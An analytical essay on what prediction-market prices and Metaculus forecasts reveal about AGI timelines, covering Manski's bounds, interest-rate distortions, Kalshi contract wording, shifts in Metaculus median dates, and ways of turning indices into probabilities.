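A market price is a probability only under certain conditions. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) worked out what can be inferred from a price when traders disagree. In his model, traders care only about expected profit, and their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. Traders who think the event is more likely than the price suggests spend their whole budget on "yes" contracts, and everyone else spends theirs on "no".

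Every yes contract is matched with a no contract. When yes costs $0.30, no costs $0.70, so 30% of the money is on yes and 70% is on no. The price therefore shows that 30% of the money belongs to people who put the chance above 30%, but not how far above.

At one extreme, the 70% could think the event impossible while the other 30% put its chance barely above 0.30. The mean belief would then be about 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. At the other extreme, the 70% could put the chance just below 0.30 while the rest are certain that the event will happen, which gives 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.51. For a price π,

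π² < mean belief < 2π − π²

A price of 0.50 allows any mean from 0.25 to 0.75, but a price of 0.95 allows only 0.90 to just under 1.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that few people bet everything they have whenever they disagree with a price. They assume "log utility", under which losing half one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it pleases. A trader then buys

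contracts = wealth × (belief − price) ÷ (price × (1 − price))

With $1,000 and a belief of 0.40, the trader buys 476 contracts at $0.30 and spends $143, whereas a trader in Manski's model would spend the full $1,000. Because purchases are now proportional to the gap between belief and price, supply and demand balance exactly when the price equals the mean belief. If optimists are richer than pessimists, the price is the average belief weighted by wealth.

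Under other attitudes to risk, price and mean belief differ, but usually only slightly. Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that the gap is typically within one percentage point when beliefs span ten points, and generally very small for prices between $0.20 and $0.80. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on President Bush's re-election cost $0.55, and about 62% of people in polls thought he was the more likely winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the mean belief consistent with both figures was close to 0.55 under every set of assumptions they tried.

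A market price is harder to read as a probability for AGI than for an election the next day. Beliefs about AGI vary widely, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz caution that their result, that prices are usually close to traders' average belief, may fail in such cases, especially if traders fall into two camps. They also assume that the event affects a trader's wealth only through the contract. But AGI could sharply raise the value of a trader's shares or put a programmer out of work, and the programmer might sensibly buy yes contracts as insurance, paying more than their own beliefs justify.

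Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) calls Manski's paper "something of a red herring". It argues that supporters of prediction markets claim only that the price is a good predictor, perhaps the best available, and that Manski doesn't offer a better way to combine people's information. That seems right but incomplete. A user needs to know whether events priced at 30 cents happen about 30% of the time, whatever traders believe on average. Researchers can check this for elections and sport, where thousands of contracts have paid out or expired. AGI arrives at most once, so trust in the price of an AGI contract has to rest on the record of markets in quite different things.

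### The cost of waiting and payouts nobody can use

Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 50% chance, the contract pays in four years, and safe savings earn 4% a year. A yes contract is then worth

0.50 ÷ 1.04⁴ ≈ $0.43

today, and so is a no contract. But the prices of the two have to add up to $1. Nobody wants yes above $0.43, and nobody wants no above $0.43, which corresponds to yes below $0.57. Anywhere between those two prices, no trader has a reason to correct the market.

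Prices stray further from the probability when an event is unlikely. If the chance is 2%, a no contract is worth 0.98 ÷ 1.17 ≈ $0.84, so betting against the event pays only when yes costs more than 16 cents. A market could therefore show 15% for years even if every trader puts the chance at 2%. The problem disappears if the platform pays the going interest rate on money held in contracts. Kalshi, a US prediction-market exchange, began paying interest on open positions in 2024.

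Thin trading adds noise to prediction-market prices. If the highest bid is 20 cents and the lowest asking price is 35 cents, someone who spends $3.50 on ten contracts sets the latest price at 35 cents.

The price of an AI contract can also be lower than the probability traders assign to the event, because the event could make the payout worthless. Suppose traders think AGI has a 30% chance, but that in a third of those cases nobody will be alive to collect or money will no longer matter. A yes contract then has a 20% chance of a useful payout, and a no contract has a 70% chance. The two are equally good value at a yes price of 0.20 ÷ 0.90 ≈ $0.22, so the market shows 22% instead of 30%.

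Forecasts made without money have the same weakness. On Metaculus, the combined forecast of 168 people is a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. If humans did go extinct, none of the forecasters would be alive to lose points.

### Kalshi, Polymarket and Metaculus

A prediction-market probability depends heavily on the contract's wording. Kalshi's AGI contracts, according to the rules in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pay if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the source used to settle them. In early April 2026 the market put the probability of an announcement at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. By Manski's formula, the 44% is compatible with traders' mean belief being anywhere from 19% to 69%.

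These prices estimate the chance that OpenAI will announce AGI. Nvidia's chief executive could not trigger a payout by declaring that Astra had achieved AGI, because he doesn't speak for OpenAI. OpenAI could also build AGI without announcing it, or announce it for commercial reasons. Caruso points out that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once contained its own definition of AGI, tied to a profit threshold, and that the clause disappeared in April 2026. A change like that can alter OpenAI's reasons to announce AGI without any change in its models.

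Polymarket, the other large real-money market, takes bets in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. If traders dispute an outcome, holders of a separate digital token vote on it. In 2025 traders disputed whether the outfit Ukraine's President Zelenskyy wore to a NATO summit was a suit. They are unlikely to find it easier to agree on whether AGI has been achieved. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes the harsher complaint that prediction markets and Metaculus offer few questions of general interest and that people constantly game the resolution criteria.

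Metaculus combines forecasts from people who earn points for accuracy. It isn't a market, so it has no prices and forecasters don't tie up money. Manski's bounds and the cost of waiting therefore don't apply. But someone who leaves an old forecast in place loses much less than a trader who holds a bad position.

In late October 2026, the Metaculus median was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first general one. A median date means a 50% chance by that day, so Metaculus forecasters gave weakly general AI a better than even chance of arriving before 2028. Kalshi's price in April implied a 26% chance of an OpenAI announcement by the same deadline. The two forecasts are compatible because they concern different events and were made six months apart.

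### A date that moved the wrong way

The best-known forecast of AI's arrival moved later for about a year, although one might expect such forecasts to move earlier if AI keeps improving. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question set by the user Anthony (2020), has collected forecasts since January 2020. The table shows the combined forecast on four dates, with quartiles that enclose its middle half.

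| Date | Median for weakly general AI | Quartiles | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | November 2030 |

Metaculus' median forecast date moved almost 14 months later between July 2025 and June 2026. Capex, the stock of AI chips and the best ECI score all rose over the same period, so an index built from those series would have risen even as the forecast date moved later. By October 2026 the date had moved most of the way back.

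Those two readings were 11 months apart. In that time, the wait until the median date went from a little under 22 months to 24, so forecasters still expected AI in about two years. If progress had matched their expectations, the wait should have shrunk by nearly a year.

One possible explanation is the wording. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* gives an early version of the criteria, under which a single "unified" system has to do four things:

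- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that converse like people;
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

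Some resolution criteria have little to do with how capable the best models are. A developer that trains on much of the internet may be unable to show that its training data included fewer than ten SAT exams. A related Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous". In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* relayed a post in which Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, said that different models had met three of the four criteria and only the Atari game was left. If so, the resolution date may depend on when somebody runs the game test under the right conditions.

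The other Metaculus question supports this explanation. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved eight months later, while the median for general AI moved four months earlier. If forecasters had come to expect slower AI progress overall, they would probably have moved both dates later.

The criteria also allow a date in the past, because the question resolves to the day a qualifying system first became public, even if the judges accept it later. The October 2026 forecast had a lower quartile of 23 September, so a quarter of its probability was on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may think that an existing system qualifies, and others may not have updated their forecasts. If a reader rules out the past dates, the median moves to the original 62.5th percentile, roughly a year later, in 2028.

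A second explanation is that the forecasters changed. This could easily have moved the date in the question's early years, since the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747 by 2023, when The Decoder reported a median of January 2026. It is less convincing for 2025 and 2026, because fewer than 100 people joined between July 2025, when the question had 1,663 forecasters, and the following June, when it had about 1,700. But Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the date also depends on which earlier forecasters return to update theirs.

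Named forecasters give a cleaner test because the group stays the same, so new participants can't explain a shift in their forecasts. FutureSearch tracked when several named forecasters expected AI to automate most cognitive work. During 2025, nearly everyone who changed their date moved it later, and the Metaculus forecast also moved later.

The third explanation is that forecasters had already expected more growth than occurred. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, such as a time horizon of eight hours by the time GPT-5 came out. It concludes that AGI before 2029 is substantially less likely than it had seemed, because progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

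An invented example shows how this works. A forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI is on a fast path, with a 60% chance of AGI by 2029, or on a slow one, with a 20% chance. The overall chance is 40%. An ordinary year of growth has a probability of 80% on the slow path and 20% on the fast one. If the year turns out to be ordinary, the probability of the slow path rises to 80%, and

chance of AGI = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%

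AI improved that year, so an index would have risen, but the forecast fell from 40% to 28% because AI didn't improve enough. After an exceptional year, the forecast would have risen to 52%, and the average of 28% and 52% is the original 40%.

Expected growth is probably the best explanation for 2025, when Metaculus and the named forecasters moved together. It doesn't fit the first half of 2026. All the named forecasters who updated between January and April moved their dates earlier, but the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was later in June than it had been the previous October. Wording and old forecasts seem more likely causes for that period. The change by October 2026 looks like a broad shift of opinion, since the two Metaculus medians moved earlier by about 10 and 27 months.

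Metaculus users can vote on factors that might move the forecast date, but the votes don't help choose between explanations. In October 2025, an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna had 22 votes, while long-term contracts for compute had none.

Anyone who uses such a date to judge AI progress, as Andrews and Farboodi did in their study of bond yields, inherits these problems.

### Turning an index into a probability

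Economists do convert indicators into probabilities. Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin, in *The Yield Curve as a Predictor of U.S. Recessions* (1996), used the gap between the interest rates on ten-year and three-month US government debt. Their model is

chance of a recession four quarters ahead = Φ(a + b × gap)

where Φ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and a and b come from past data. In their estimates, a gap of 1.21 percentage points means a 5% chance of recession, a gap of about zero means 25%, and a gap of −0.82, with short-term rates above long-term ones, means 50%.

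The model works because recessions recur. The data from 1960 to 1995 contain six, which is enough to compare the gap before a recession with the gap at other times but is still a small sample. In 2023 the New York Fed's version of the model put the chance that the US would be in recession a year later at about 70%, and no recession came.

AGI has no past cases at all. Suppose the builder has 15 quarters of index values and, in each of them, no AGI. If p is the chance of AGI in any one quarter, the probability of that record is

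(1 − p)¹⁵

which is highest when p is zero. The fitted model would therefore give a 0% chance of AGI at every index value, including values far above any yet seen. But the record is almost as uninformative as it looks. With p at 18%, there would still be a 5% chance of 15 quarters without AGI, and 18% a quarter compounds to about 80% over two years. The data alone can't exclude anything from 0% to 80%.

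A builder can define the event as a value of the index. Epoch AI's trend line for the best ECI score reached 167.7 in early November 2026 and rises 14 points a year, so it would be at about 182 a year later. Assuming a normally distributed forecast error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance of a score above 180 at that point is about 63%, and the chance of one above 190 is about 5%. Both are proper probabilities, and anyone can score them against the result in November 2027. They become probabilities of AGI only if someone decides which score amounts to AGI, and that decision affects the probability far more than the data do.

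The builder could also ask forecasters how likely some event would be if the index reached 180. AI systems may soon make such forecasts cheap to obtain. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions like this one, they did significantly worse.

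### An index made of forecasts

Metaculus also builds indexes from probabilities, combining forecasts on several questions into one number from −100 to 100 (Hickman, 2025, *Announcing Indexes*). The first, the AGI Readiness Index, concerns how well prepared the world would be if AGI arrived in 2030.

Participants at a workshop in November 2024 each proposed three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before AGI. They narrowed these to eight, and each participant distributed ten points among them. Two questions tied for first in the preliminary results. One was whether laws would require AI developers to follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent. The other was whether there would be a public list of AI safety incidents.

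If every question counts as good news when the answer is yes, such an index can take the form

index = 100 × (w₁(2p₁ − 1) + w₂(2p₂ − 1) + …)

where each p is a forecast and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety laws have a weight of 0.5 and a 60% chance, the incident list a weight of 0.3 and an 80% chance, and a global treaty on sharing AGI's benefits a weight of 0.2 and a 10% chance. The index is then 10 + 18 − 16 = 12.

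The index value of 12 doesn't mean there is a 12% chance that the world will be ready. The weighted average of the three forecasts, 56%, isn't the probability of any event either. The chance that all three forecast events happen is about 5% if they are independent.

Hickman describes the index's value as, in a sense, a forecast of where the index will stand once every question has resolved, so unlike most indices, it can turn out right or wrong. If the laws and the incident list come about and the treaty doesn't, the index in the example ends at 60. But no outcome can show that the treaty deserved a weight of 0.2, and Hickman invites readers to disagree with the weights. The AGI condition is also easy to overlook. The treaty question on Metaculus is only whether there will be a treaty before 2 January 2030, so its forecast also covers futures without AGI.

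| Instrument | Question it answers | When anyone can score it |
|---|---|---|
| Composite indicator of capability | How capable are the best AI systems now, on the builder's scale? | Only indirectly, against other measures |
| 90% band around the indicator | In what range does that capability probably lie? | In simulations, or when the band is for something observable |
| Singularity Index | How much of the way to superintelligence has AI come, in experts' judgement? | Not until the threshold has a precise definition |
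| Kalshi or Polymarket contract | What will traders pay now for $1 if the event happens under the contract's rules? | At the deadline, or earlier if the event happens |
| Metaculus median date | By when do forecasters see an even chance that a system meets the listed criteria? | When the question resolves |
| Yield-curve model | How likely is a recession in a year, judging by past yield curves? | Four quarters later |
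| AGI Readiness Index | How favourable are the forecasts on eight chosen questions, given the weights? | When all the questions resolve, except for the weights |
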